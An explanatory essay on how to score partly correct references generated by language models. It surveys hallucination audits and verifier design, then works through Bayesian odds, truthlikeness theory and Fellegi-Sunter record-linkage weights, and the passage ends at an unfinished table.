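# Scoring partial correctness in model-generated references and factual claims

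## What a model-generated reference is and how it is checked

A bibliographic reference is a short description of a published work that helps a reader find it. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write references on request, and many of these are only partly correct. For example, a reference may give the wrong year for a real paper or list the wrong authors for a real title. People usually call these errors hallucinations, but they use the same word for references to papers that don't exist. Many reference checkers are similarly coarse and label each reference either real or fake.

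Statisticians use probabilistic record linkage to decide whether two imperfect records, such as two hospital files with differently spelled surnames, describe the same thing. The method gives a weight to each agreement and disagreement between the records and adds up the weights. It might be a better way to score partly correct references, but to judge whether its scores would be trustworthy, we need to know what such a reference contains and what a checker does with it.

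### A small record that a model can fill by guessing

The fields of a reference are the title, author list, year, venue (a journal or conference), and often a volume, page range, and identifier such as a DOI. Each field has its own correct value in some publisher's database, so any one can be wrong while the others are right.

A language model can fill all of these fields without consulting any database. It generates text piece by piece, each piece likely given the ones before, so it can produce a likely author list for a title whether or not the paper exists. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in the journal *Nature*, examined one AI-written reference to an article on single-session interventions for mental health. The article does not exist, but its supposed first author has published on such interventions for teenagers, and both supposed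 co-authors have published with that person. The journal is real, the volume number fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI begins as the journal's genuine DOIs do, but it does not resolve. Because each field is plausible, a reader who looks at them one by one sees nothing odd.

The model's guesses are more accurate when the facts appeared often in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that even when facts follow no pattern, models seldom get them wrong if people mention them all the time, as with Einstein's birthday. Page numbers and fourth authors also follow no pattern, but few people mention them. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 100 computer-science references from memory. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. References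 were more accurate for papers with more citations, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced records almost word for word. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) requested references on 24 topics from 38 models and likewise found that recall grows with the size of the model and the frequency of the topic.

Some fields of a reference are wrong far more often than others. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and had models without web search supply it. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the co-authors were invented. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026),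 in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 computer-science references from nine models and also found that authors were the least accurate field.

Models often make errors in references even when they can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of a paper and asked for the full entry, which is easier than proposing a reference from scratch. The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every field.

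### From text to verdict

A verifier is a program or model that checks references against outside records. It usually extracts the reference's fields, retrieves candidate records from databases, compares the reference with them, and gives a verdict on the reference.

Extracting references from a PDF is difficult because each one is an unlabelled run of characters, and the verifier has to work out where the authors stop and the title starts. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports that a rule-based parser recovered the author field correctly in 85.6% of cases, and that this rose to 98.2% when a language model reread the same text. Extraction can also damage identifiers. If the space after a DOI disappears, the next word gets joined to it and the lookup fails, so a valid reference appears to have an invented identifier. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*,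 avoided most of these problems by reading reference lists from the authors' source files.

For retrieval, the verifier looks up the identifier if the reference has one, and otherwise searches by title. Each record that comes back is a candidate record, a possible match for the reference. Four databases recur in this work:

- Crossref holds the descriptions of works whose publishers register DOIs through it.
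- OpenAlex is an open index that also includes works without a Crossref DOI.
- Semantic Scholar adds coverage of computer science and biomedicine.
- DBLP specialises in computer science.

None of these databases is complete. When Rao and Callison-Burch searched DBLP by title, they found 216 of 247 artificial-intelligence papers but only 22 of 250 papers on quantum computing, most of which appear in physics journals. A verifier that relied on DBLP alone would report most of the quantum computing papers as missing. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a work does not exist. İlter labels a reference "not found" only if every lookup ran without a match, and "not checked" if a lookup broke down, because an incomplete search is no evidence that the work does not exist.

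Before comparing, the verifier removes differences that carry no information. It puts titles in lower case, strips punctuation, and treats a conference's abbreviation and full name as equal. The results then depend on how strict the matching rule is. Rao and Callison-Burch counted 90.7% of author fields as correct when only the first author's surname had to match, and 79.6% of the same fields when every surname did. Some of the entries that failed only the stricter test had real mistakes, such as missing co-authors, while others differed only in how they wrote an accent or a surname prefix.

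The decision usually depends on similarity thresholds. İlter accepts a title as a match at 85% similarity or more, and calls anything from 50% to 85% a partial match. The partial-match range is ambiguous because it can include both distorted references to real papers and invented references that resemble real papers. Of the 13 references that İlter finally judged fabricated, the automatic check had classed eight as partial matches.

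Naser (2026) had the same difficulty on a larger scale in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, which checked 69,557 generated references. Of the references that the verifier could not confirm, only 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases, and more than half scored just under the cut-off. Naser had a second model search the web for 75 references from this latter group, and 71 were real. Much of what the audit counted as hallucination was therefore real literature that had scored below the cut-off.

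### What a DOI does and does not prove

The identifier looks more like proof than any other field in a reference. A DOI is a string with a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, such as 10.1000/182. According to the DOI Foundation's *The Identifier*, it can stand for any physical, digital or abstract object. In ISO's standard, *Information and documentation — Digital object identifier system*, the initials mean "digital identifier of an object". Resolving a DOI means submitting the string to the DOI system, in use since 1998, which redirects the user to the address the registrant has attached, usually a web page.

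A DOI that resolves has been registered for some item. Crossref staff write in *Scholarly Metadata as Trust Signals* (2024) that a DOI shows only that the item exists and is no signal of its quality. It also doesn't show that the item is the work named in the rest of the reference. Topaz and colleagues found the exact title of a real study on cardiovascular adipose tissue paired with an identifier from the biomedical index PubMed that belonged to an orthodontics paper. Human authors or their software also make this mistake. İlter found 41 references to real works with faulty identifiers, and in 30 of them the identifier led to a different work.

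A DOI that fails to resolve proves just as little, since it may only contain a typing error. The digital library of ACM, the computing society, also displays some identifiers beginning with 10.5555 that look like DOIs but never resolve because nobody has registered them. Crossref's *PIDs in research infrastructure policy* describes an identifier as a label whose value depends on the metadata and services around it. A careful verifier therefore resolves the DOI, fetches the title on record and compares it with the title in the reference.

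### Corrupted, fabricated and chimeric references

A corrupted reference points to an identifiable real work but gets one or more fields wrong, while a fabricated reference describes a publication that does not exist. Some fabricated references combine pieces of real publications, and İlter calls these chimeric. The mental-health article in *Nature* is one example. Another is a marketing reference that Niimi obtained from GPT-4.1, with some author names from one real source, the start of its title from another and its journal from a third.

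"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is a real paper that can illustrate the difference. It describes a method in which a language model criticises its own draft and then rewrites it. The paper has sixteen authors, was posted on the preprint server arXiv in March 2023 and appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS the same year.

Reference A, a constructed example, reads: Madaan et al. (2024), "Self-Refine: Iterative Improvement with Self-Feedback", arXiv. The first author is right, one word of the title is wrong, the year is off by one, and there is no identifier. It is unclear whether the venue counts as an error. Rao and Callison-Burch hold that a reference to the arXiv version of a conference paper cites another version of the work and is not a hallucination. Yet their scoring marked "arXiv preprint" as an incorrect venue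 for a paper published at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their data listed an arXiv version for only five of 247 artificial-intelligence papers, so the rule could rarely apply in that field.

Reference B is a real example that İlter found in a survey paper on language models during an audit. It has the correct arXiv identifier for Self-Refine, but its author list is invented and its title has the words "with GPT-4" added.

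A is clearly a corrupted reference. B is harder to classify. Its identifier leads to a real and clearly related paper, so it could be called a badly corrupted reference to Self-Refine, but İlter judged it chimeric. In the same audit, another reference inserted the words "More Trustworthy" into the title of a paper on how models refuse requests, and İlter counted it as a real work with altered metadata. The additions to the two titles are similar, but B also lists authors who did not write the paper. The distinction is defensible, but it rests on one person's judgement because no second coder checked the verdicts.

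### Why one label treats both badly

A verifier that labels each reference true or false, and requires every field to be correct for "true", would label both A and B false. A reader could correct A in a minute, yet it gets the same label as a reference with an invented author list. Some conferences now reject papers over fabricated references, so an editor who took "false" to mean "made up" could punish whoever wrote A, even though the paper it cites exists.

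A verifier that accepts any working identifier makes the opposite mistake. It passes B but cannot confirm A, which has no identifier. Checking the first author's surname sorts this pair correctly, but it would also pass references with a correct first author and invented co-authors, the error that Topaz and colleagues found most often in references to real papers with working identifiers.

The two references also call for different responses. Li and colleagues observe that a wrong detail in a reference to a real paper needs correcting, an invented paper is grounds for rejection, and some cases should stay uncertain. With only a true/false label, an editor can't tell which cases are uncertain or which field is wrong.

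### Odds, and what a flag is worth

Any verifier makes mistakes. For example, suppose a verifier checks 1,000 references, of which 20 are fabricated and 980 are valid, leaving aside corrupted ones. It flags 18 of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 49 of the valid ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Valid | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

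The detection rate, or recall, is the share of fabricated references that the verifier flags, here 18 of 20 (90%). The false positive rate is the share of valid references that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980 (5%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 of 67 (about 27%). Nearly three in four flagged references are therefore valid, even though the detection rate is high and the false positive rate is low.

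Odds make the reason easier to see. They compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 20 in 1,000 becomes odds of 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Bayes' rule gives the change in the odds when evidence arrives:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

The verifier is 18 times as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a valid one, since 90% divided by 5% is 18. Multiplying the initial odds of fabrication, 1 to 49, by 18 gives 18 to 49. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, 18 ÷ 67, which is the 27% from the table. For an unflagged reference, the ratio is 10% to 95%, so the odds of fabrication fall to 2 to 931, a probability of about 0.2%.

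If the same verifier checks 1,000 references and 500 are fabricated, it catches 450 of those and wrongly flags 25 real ones, so its precision is 450 of 475, or about 95%. That share of fabricated references is close to what Topaz and colleagues found across the models they tested, where 55.4% of responses were fabricated. The verifier's detection rate and false positive rate are the same as before, and only the base rate, the share of all references that are fabricated, has changed. An editor who does not know the base rate cannot tell how far to trust a flag.

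## Four things a "partly correct" score can measure

An editor who receives a score of 0.7 for a reference, instead of a flag, still has to know what the 0.7 measures. It could be any of four quantities:

- Match probability is the probability that the reference and a particular database record describe the same work.
- Field accuracy is the share of the reference's fields that are correct.
- Closeness is how near a wrong value is to the true one. A year that is off by one is closer than a year that is off by twenty, though field accuracy counts both as errors.
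- Source support is how far the cited work backs up the sentence that cites it.

References A (wrong year, one wrong title word) and B (right identifier, invented authors, extended title) show how these come apart.

| | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Match probability | High: no other paper fits | High: the identifier and most of the title lead to one paper |
| Field accuracy | 1 or 2 of 4 fields, depending on whether "arXiv" is a correct venue | 1 of 3 (identifier right, title and authors wrong) |
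| Closeness of the title | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Source support | Depends on the citing sentence | Depends on the citing sentence |

To get the title figures, divide the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other by the length of the longer title, then subtract the result from one. Turning "Refinement" into "Improvement" takes six edits in a title of 53 characters, which gives 0.89. B's extra words add eleven characters, which gives 0.83 if the rest of its title is right.

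B clearly identifies Self-Refine even though the authors it lists are invented. It can also score higher than A on field accuracy, since A has only one correct field in four if "arXiv" counts as a wrong venue. An editor who ranked the two by field accuracy would then trust the reference with invented authors more.

Source support is independent of all this. Madaan and colleagues report that Self-Refine improved outputs by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, with no additional training. Their paper supports a sentence that cites it for that gain but not one that cites it for a new training method, however many fields of the reference are correct. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, likewise points out that a verified citation proves that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence.

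### Degree of belief and degree of truth

Match probability is the degree of belief that a statement such as "this reference describes Self-Refine" is true, assuming the statement is either true or false.

A "partly correct" score can also measure degree of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry explains that in fuzzy logic a statement can be totally false (0), totally true (1) or partly true (anything between). This suits vague statements such as "this person is old". Someone who knows the person's exact age may still think the statement is only partly true. "The title is nearly right" is vague in the same way.

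One way to tell them apart is to consider how the number would change if we knew all the facts. A degree of belief would move to 0 or 1, but the closeness of A's title would stay at 0.89 because nobody was uncertain about the title.

The two kinds of number also combine differently. Suppose "the title is right" and "the authors are right" each get 0.5. A common rule in fuzzy logic gives "both are right" the lower of the two values, which is 0.5. If the numbers are probabilities, the result depends on how the errors are correlated. It is 0.5 if the two fields are always right or wrong together, 0.25 if they are independent, and 0 if exactly one of them is always right. This matters for references because their errors cluster. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for testing verifiers, found that hallucinated references from real papers usually had several defects at once.

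B doesn't fit either reading well, because İlter knew what was wrong with each field and still had to use judgement to classify it. So "describes the same work" may be vague, and more facts won't always settle whether it applies. Jonathan Lawry, an engineering mathematician, has proposed a framework that assigns probabilities to models in which a statement can be true, false or borderline. This framework can distinguish high confidence that B is a borderline case from low confidence that B is a match, which an ordinary match probability can't do.

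### Closeness to the truth

Philosophers of science have studied closeness to the truth under the names truthlikeness and verisimilitude. The modern debate began with Karl Popper, who thought that science progresses through theories that are false but improve on earlier ones. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes a passage in which Popper wants to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not true, is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

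Popper defined one theory as closer to the truth than another if it has all of the other's true consequences and no false consequences that the other lacks, and does better on at least one of these counts. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory.

For example, suppose someone corrects the year in Reference A to 2023 but leaves the wrong title. The new version seems closer to the truth, and it has a true consequence that A lacks, that the year is 2023. But it also has a false consequence that A lacks, that "the title includes 'Improvement' and the year is 2023". This statement is false because of the title, and A doesn't imply it because A gives the year as 2024. So the corrected version isn't closer to the truth by Popper's definition.

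Whenever a false theory gains a truth, it also gains a new falsehood, which combines that truth with one of the theory's remaining falsehoods. If a theory instead drops the falsehood g but keeps the falsehood f, it also loses a truth, "if f, then g", which is true because f is false. Under Popper's definition, references that contain any error therefore can't get partial credit.

Graham Oddie and Ilkka Niiniluoto developed accounts based on similarity instead. These measure how far each possible state of affairs is from the actual one. For a reference, each complete set of field values is one possibility, and the simplest distance is the number of wrong fields. Field accuracy is the crudest form of this measure. A finer version would also use the size of each error.

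A less precise statement leaves several possibilities open. Oddie scores it by their average distance from the truth. Niiniluoto combines the nearest possibility's distance from the truth with a penalty for the total distance of them all.

The difference shows up with dates. Self-Refine appeared on arXiv in March 2023, so "2023" is true but less precise, while "April 2023" is false by one month. Oddie's averaging account puts the false date closer to the truth, because April is one month from March and the months of 2023 are on average four months from it. Popper's definition never puts a false statement closer than a true one. The result on Niiniluoto's account depends on the weights.

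Most citation styles ask only for a year, so it would be strange to mark "2023" down. That judgment depends on what references are for, which no general theory of closeness can tell us. A designer also can't simply combine the best features of each theory. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proved that adding the demands of either Popperian approach to a strong version of the similarity approach brings back the defect that made Popper's definition fail.

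### How the choice of fields changes the score

Miller also objected that, in the similarity accounts, closeness depends on the language used to describe the facts. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy has one error, and a forecast of cold, dry and still has three.

The weather can also be described with the terms "hot", "Minnesotan" (hot if and only if rainy) and "Arizonan" (hot if and only if windy). The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The forecast of cold, rainy and windy is now wrong on all three terms, while the forecast of cold, dry and still is wrong only about "hot". This reverses the ranking, although both vocabularies can express the same facts.

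Bibliographic fields have several natural descriptions, which weakens, for references, the reply that "Minnesotan" is an artificial term and that closeness should use more natural ones. For example, a page range can be described naturally by its first and last pages or by its first page and number of pages. Suppose an article is on pages 100–110, and one reference to it gives 200–210 while another gives 90–110. If the fields are first page and last page, 200–210 has two errors and 90–110 has one. If the fields are first page and number of pages, 200–210 has one error, because the length is right, and 90–110 has two.

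A more common problem is how finely to divide the fields. A reference to Self-Refine with the right title, year and venue but sixteen wrong authors scores 75% (3 of 4) if the author list is one field, and 16% (3 of 19) if each author is a field. Rao and Callison-Burch note that studies of citation errors use from three to more than seven fields, which makes the results hard to compare.

Niiniluoto responds to Miller by accepting that closeness is relative to the interests behind an inquiry. This works well for references, which must credit the right people and let readers find the work. A designer can choose and weight fields for those purposes, as long as the choice is public.

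The objection applies less to match probability. Replacing the last page with the number of pages neither adds nor removes information, so a correctly computed probability stays the same. But it can change if the calculation treats related fields as independent.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a reference gives the arXiv preprint of a paper that later appeared at a conference. The match probability is high if a match means the same work, and low if it means the same version. Field accuracy falls if the verifier compares the reference with the conference record. *CiteAudit* (2026), another benchmark for verifiers, allows the year to differ between preprint and final version. HALLMARK includes a hallucination type in which a preprint has the wrong venue and a shifted year, but Kim and colleagues could not trace this type to any documented incident and added it as a stress test.

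Authors also rename papers, so a reference can give a title that was correct when someone wrote it but looks nothing like the current one. arXiv's lookup service returns only the latest title, so İlter also compared each reference with the title of the paper's first version. Without that step, a low closeness score may only mean that the title has changed.

Shortened author lists are the hardest of the three. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found a reference to a brain-imaging study of programmers that lists Krueger, Santander, Weimer and Leach but omits Huang and Liu from the middle of the six-author list. Every name given is correct and the paper is easy to find, but two people lose credit. "Krueger et al." would have omitted more names but would be acceptable, because readers know from "et al." that names are missing.

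How such cases are treated greatly affects the count. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references from computing-education papers where the reference's listed authors seemed not to match the publisher's record. Using a scheme adapted from Li and colleagues, they coded 225 as having hallucinated author fields, and missing authors were by far the most common fault. They then rechecked those 225, along with 239 references whose titles matched nothing, using their own stricter definition, which requires verifiably fabricated information and does not count omissions. Only 30 of the 464 counted as hallucinated.

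### Competing definitions of a hallucinated reference

The largest audit of language-processing conferences uses a rule based on counting errors. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) collected all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, including workshops. They extracted about 740,000 references and kept those that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue. They then selected a reference as a candidate for checking by hand if no title in their databases reached a similarity of 0.9, which left 4,104 candidates in 2,950 papers.

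Sakai and colleagues called a candidate hallucinated if they could find no corresponding paper. They also did so if they found a similar paper but could not match at least two key attributes, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers, to any reliable source. Requiring two mismatches protects authors who made a single mistake. They found 295 papers with at least one hallucinated reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

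They describe these figures as a lower bound, and the title screen is one reason to agree. A reference with a real title and invented authors passes the screen, so nobody applies the two-attribute rule to it. Such references are common. Of the 30 that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 had a real title, and all 17 had at least some fabricated authors.

Other papers define a hallucinated reference differently. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts only non-existent works and substantial author mismatches, and ignores differences in venue or year. *CiteAudit* labels any reference with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated, while Li and colleagues require only one wrong field. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) has a middle label, "partially valid", for references that overlap with a real work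 but contain errors.

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, changed its definition of a hallucinated reference within about a month. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues) did not count a reference if its title and authors clearly matched a real source, however wrong the rest was. The next report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues), counted references with paraphrased titles or with extra or missing authors, unless a person could plausibly have made the error.

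Applied to A and B, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Not hallucinated, unless the year is a key attribute | Hallucinated |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Not hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| *CiteAudit* | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Li and colleagues | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Esau and colleagues | Unclear | Hallucinated |
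| Shmatko and colleagues | Hallucinated, unless the error looks human | Hallucinated |
| Misra and Udandarao | Partially valid | Partially valid |

The definitions mostly give the same result for B but differ on A. A is unclear under GPTZero's earlier definition because "clearly match" leaves room for judgement. That report's list of confirmed hallucinations includes a reference with the right authors and conference, a "somewhat different" title and the wrong year, which is almost exactly A's pattern.

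Some definitions also cover whether a source supports the claim. The one in the blog post *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* includes AI-generated references to real sources that don't support the claim, which Tay treats as a separate problem. A rate computed under the blog post's definition combines two problems that need different checks.

The reported rate for the same data depends on the definition used. İlter's 13 fabricated references are 0.14% of the 9,012 that could be checked. Adding the four that point to real works under an altered title or author name makes 17, and adding the 41 real works with faulty identifiers makes 58, or 0.64%, more than four times the original rate. Kim and colleagues found that the definition also changes which verifier ranks first.

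Differences in procedure can affect reported rates more than differences in definition. Russinovich and colleagues report that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two likely hallucinated references. GPTZero used a broader definition but listed cases in only about 1% of the 4,841 papers it scanned from the same conference. Its list was partial, giving 100 confirmed examples out of what the company said were hundreds.

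### The case for a yes-or-no label

One reasonable response to this disagreement is to keep a binary label and agree on what it means. Russinovich and colleagues argue that references are easier to audit than technical claims because a reference either resolves to a real work with compatible authorship or it doesn't. Authors can understand that rule before they submit.

They can also contest it much more easily than a score of 0.34, because an author accused of inventing a paper can produce the paper. When GPTZero listed a reference from a NeurIPS paper called AutoSciDACT, the paper's authors replied that they had made a mistake in generating the reference, and they supplied the correct one.

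Finally, a binary label is easy to enforce. According to GPTZero, the machine-learning conference ICLR treats even one clear hallucinated reference as an ethics violation that could lead to rejection. A programme chair with 20,000 submissions needs a rule that doesn't require debating whether a score of 0.64 is bad enough.

I think these are good arguments for a binary decision, but they don't show that the measurement behind it should be binary.

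Every binary rule in use applies a cut-off to a graded quantity. "Substantial" author mismatch, two key attributes and a title similarity of 0.9 are all such cut-offs. The label alone does not show how close a reference was to the cut-off.

The label also doesn't show what caused the error. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent ACL 2024 paper listed in Google Scholar, and at least two papers cite it. An author who copied that entry made a careless mistake but may never have used a language model. Sakai and colleagues therefore oppose automatic penalties and say that when a paper has only a few such references, asking for a correction is often enough. İlter similarly wants verifiers to report their evidence and uncertainty instead of a single pass or fail.

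A conference could publish a rule such as "reject if no matching work exists, or if none of the listed authors wrote it", and apply it to a report that gives the match probability and the result for each field. An accused author could then point to the exact comparison that went wrong, such as a title that changed between versions. A single blended score of 0.7 would be worse for this purpose than a yes-or-no label, because the author couldn't tell which part to dispute.

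## Match weights: turning field agreements into a probability

To calculate a match probability, a verifier must weight each agreement or disagreement between a reference and a candidate record. A matching year is weak evidence because many papers appear every year, while a matching title is strong evidence. Statisticians worked out how to calculate these weights in the 1950s and 1960s, using records about people.

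### Births and marriages in British Columbia

Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (*Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, 1959) wanted to find the parents' marriage record for each birth in British Columbia, Canada, as part of a study of hereditary disease and family size. They had punched cards for 34,138 births in 1955 and 114,471 marriages from the preceding decade. Because no shared number linked the two sets, they had to rely on surnames, initials, birthplaces and ages, and about one in ten correct pairs contained a discrepancy.

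The computer first brought together births and marriages in which both partners' surnames had the same phonetic code. In one sample, 2,174 of the resulting pairs were genuine and 1,232 were coincidences. To separate them, the computer gave each agreement or disagreement a number:

log2(how often it occurs in genuine pairs) − log2(how often it occurs in accidental pairs)

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the computer could add these numbers across the items on the cards. A total of 4 meant odds of 16 to 1 that the pair was genuine, and a total of 10 meant odds of about 1,000 to 1. The procedure found about 98.3% of the possible links, and 0.7% of the links it made were false.

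The total measures how much the comparison changes the odds, not the odds themselves. The difference was small here because the odds before the comparison were fairly even, at 2,174 to 1,232.

### The Fellegi-Sunter model

Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter (1969) turned this practice into a mathematical model in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. They describe each pair of records by a comparison vector, which lists the result of comparing each field. If each field can only agree or disagree, and "arXiv" counts as a wrong venue, the vector of title, first author, year and venue for Reference A and the Self-Refine record is (disagree, agree, disagree, disagree).

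Each vector has two probabilities. The m-probability is the chance of seeing it when the two records describe the same thing, and the u-probability is the chance of seeing it when they describe different things. The match weight is log2(m/u). It is positive if the vector is more common among matching pairs and negative if it is more common among the others. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the pair matches:

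odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × 2^(match weight)

This is the same calculation as for a verifier's flag, with m/u in place of the detection rate divided by the false positive rate.

Estimating m and u for every possible vector quickly becomes impractical. Four fields that agree or disagree give 16 vectors, and ten fields give 1,024. Fellegi and Sunter therefore assume conditional independence. Among pairs that match, an error in one field must not make an error in another more or less likely. Among pairs that don't match, a chance agreement on one field must not affect the chance of agreement on another. The probabilities for the fields can then be multiplied, so their weights can be added:

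total weight = weight for title + weight for first author + weight for year + weight for venue

With this assumption, each field needs only one m-probability and one u-probability for agreement. The m-probability depends mostly on how often references to the same work contain errors or variants, and the u-probability on how often different works agree by coincidence.

Governments still use the model. The UK's Ministry of Justice (2026) links records in production with Splink, a free program that implements it.

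### Scoring Reference A

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates from real references.

| Field | m for agreement | u for agreement | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees | Reference A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.81 | −3.32 | −3.32 |
| First author | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 | −4.31 | +6.57 |
| Year | 0.85 | 0.08 | +3.41 | −2.62 | −2.62 |
| Venue | 0.70 | 0.05 | +3.81 | −1.66 | −1.66 |
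| Total | | | +23.60 | −11.91 | −1.03 |

For example, the first author agrees in 95% of matching pairs and 1% of other pairs. Agreement is therefore 95 times as likely in a matching pair, which gives a weight of log2(95), or 6.57. The title disagrees in 10% of matching pairs and 99.9% of other pairs, which gives a weight of log2(0.10/0.999), or −3.32.

A's total of −1.03 multiplies the odds by 2^(−1.03), or about 0.49. If the odds were even before the comparison, they are now 0.49 to 1, and the match probability is 0.49 ÷ 1.49, or about 0.33. By this estimate, A more likely describes some other work, although anyone who looks up Self-Refine can see that A refers to it.

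The score is low because agree/disagree comparison ignores most of the similarity a person would notice. Four of the five words in A's title are right, but the title gets the same −3.32 as "A Survey of Soil Chemistry" would. Likewise, a year off by one gets the same weight as a year off by forty. Correcting the wrong word to "Refinement" would raise the total by 13.13, which multiplies the odds by about 9,000 and brings the match probability to 0.9998. If the verifier instead accepted "arXiv" as the correct venue, the total would be +4.44 and the match probability about 0.96.

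Census records have the same problem. Winkler (1990), in *String Comparator Metrics and Enhanced Decision Rules in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*, used files with known correct pairs from three areas of the United States. Between 18% and 25% of the correct pairs did not match exactly on first name. In St Louis, a program that treated these as complete disagreements linked 7,899 of 10,291 correct pairs without human help. It linked 9,276 after Winkler added a string comparator, a function that scores the similarity of two strings from 0 to 1.

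### The odds before the comparison

A's match probability also depends on the starting odds. It is 0.82 if nine in ten of the records that a search returns are the right work, but 0.05 if only one in ten is. The documentation for Splink, from the Ministry of Justice, treats the starting odds as one more weight to add to the total.

The starting odds and the u-probabilities have to describe the same set of pairs. Suppose a verifier compared a reference with all 100 million records in a database, only one of which was right. The starting odds would be about 1 to 100 million, a weight of −26.58. Even a record that agreed with the reference on all four fields, for a total field weight of +23.60, would have a match probability of only 0.11.

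That absurd result comes from the title's u-probability. A 0.001 chance that two different works share a title may be reasonable for candidates returned by a title search, but it is far too high for works picked at random. Murray (2016), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*, explains that preselecting pairs makes matches much more common among those that remain. It also makes the remaining non-matches more alike, so they agree by chance more often. A verifier that took its starting odds from search results and its u-probabilities from random pairs would count the similar title twice, once in choosing the candidate and again in scoring it.

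### Why rare values count for more

The weight of +6.57 for an agreeing first author is an average over all authors. A shared common surname is weaker evidence than this, and a shared rare one is much stronger. Newcombe and colleagues had already noticed this with birthplaces. Two records that both listed the husband and wife as born in British Columbia were weak evidence of a match, but two that both listed Switzerland and New Zealand were much stronger evidence.

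Frequency-based weights account for this by giving each value its own weight. Suppose a share p of all records have a certain surname. Ignoring errors, two records of the same work both have it with probability p, because if one has it, the other does too. Two unrelated records both have it with probability p × p. The ratio m/u is therefore 1/p, and the weight for agreement is log2(1/p).

Suppose one paper in 50 has a first author with a certain common surname, while one in 100,000 has a first author called Madaan. The common surname gets a weight of 5.64 and Madaan gets 16.61. With the common surname, A's total is −1.96 and its match probability is 0.20. With Madaan, the total is +9.01 and the match probability is 0.998, because the rare surname outweighs the three disagreements.

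Some names are extremely common in bibliographic databases. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) cites a count of 15,980 publications by a "J. Lee" out of 15.3 million in the medical database MEDLINE.

Winkler and Thibaudeau (1991), in *An Application of the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, tested frequency-based weights for first names and surnames on the same census files. These weights, together with an adjustment for relationships between first name, sex and age, reduced the number of St Louis pairs left for clerks to review from 404 to 146. Winkler and Thibaudeau scaled the frequency-based weights down so that they would not overwhelm the evidence from other fields.

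References call for further caution because a title search tends to return papers on one topic, often by the same people, so a surname that is rare in the whole database may be common among the candidates. A language model that invents a paper may also attribute it to a well-known author in the field, and p × p does not describe that kind of agreement because it is not a coincidence.

Reference A has no identifier to compare, and missing values like this need their own rule. Fellegi's *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* (1985) gives a missing field a weight of zero. The Australian Bureau of Statistics instead calculates a weight from how often the field is missing in matching and non-matching pairs, which makes sense if the field is missing more often in one kind of pair.

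### Two thresholds and what the theorem proves

Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions about a pair of records: they match, they don't match, or a person should review them. A false link joins records of different things, and a false non-link separates records of the same thing. The user sets an acceptable rate for each of these two errors.

The rule sorts all possible comparison vectors by m/u, from highest to lowest. Starting at the top, it labels vectors as matches as long as their u-probabilities sum to no more than the tolerated rate of false links. Starting at the bottom, it labels vectors as non-matches as long as their m-probabilities sum to no more than the tolerated rate of false non-links. A person reviews the pairs whose vectors fall in between.

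With the figures used for Reference A, suppose a verifier tolerates false links in 0.1% of non-matching pairs and false non-links in 0.5% of matching pairs. The 16 vectors then divide as follows:

| Decision | Number of vectors | Range of weights | Share of matching pairs | Share of non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
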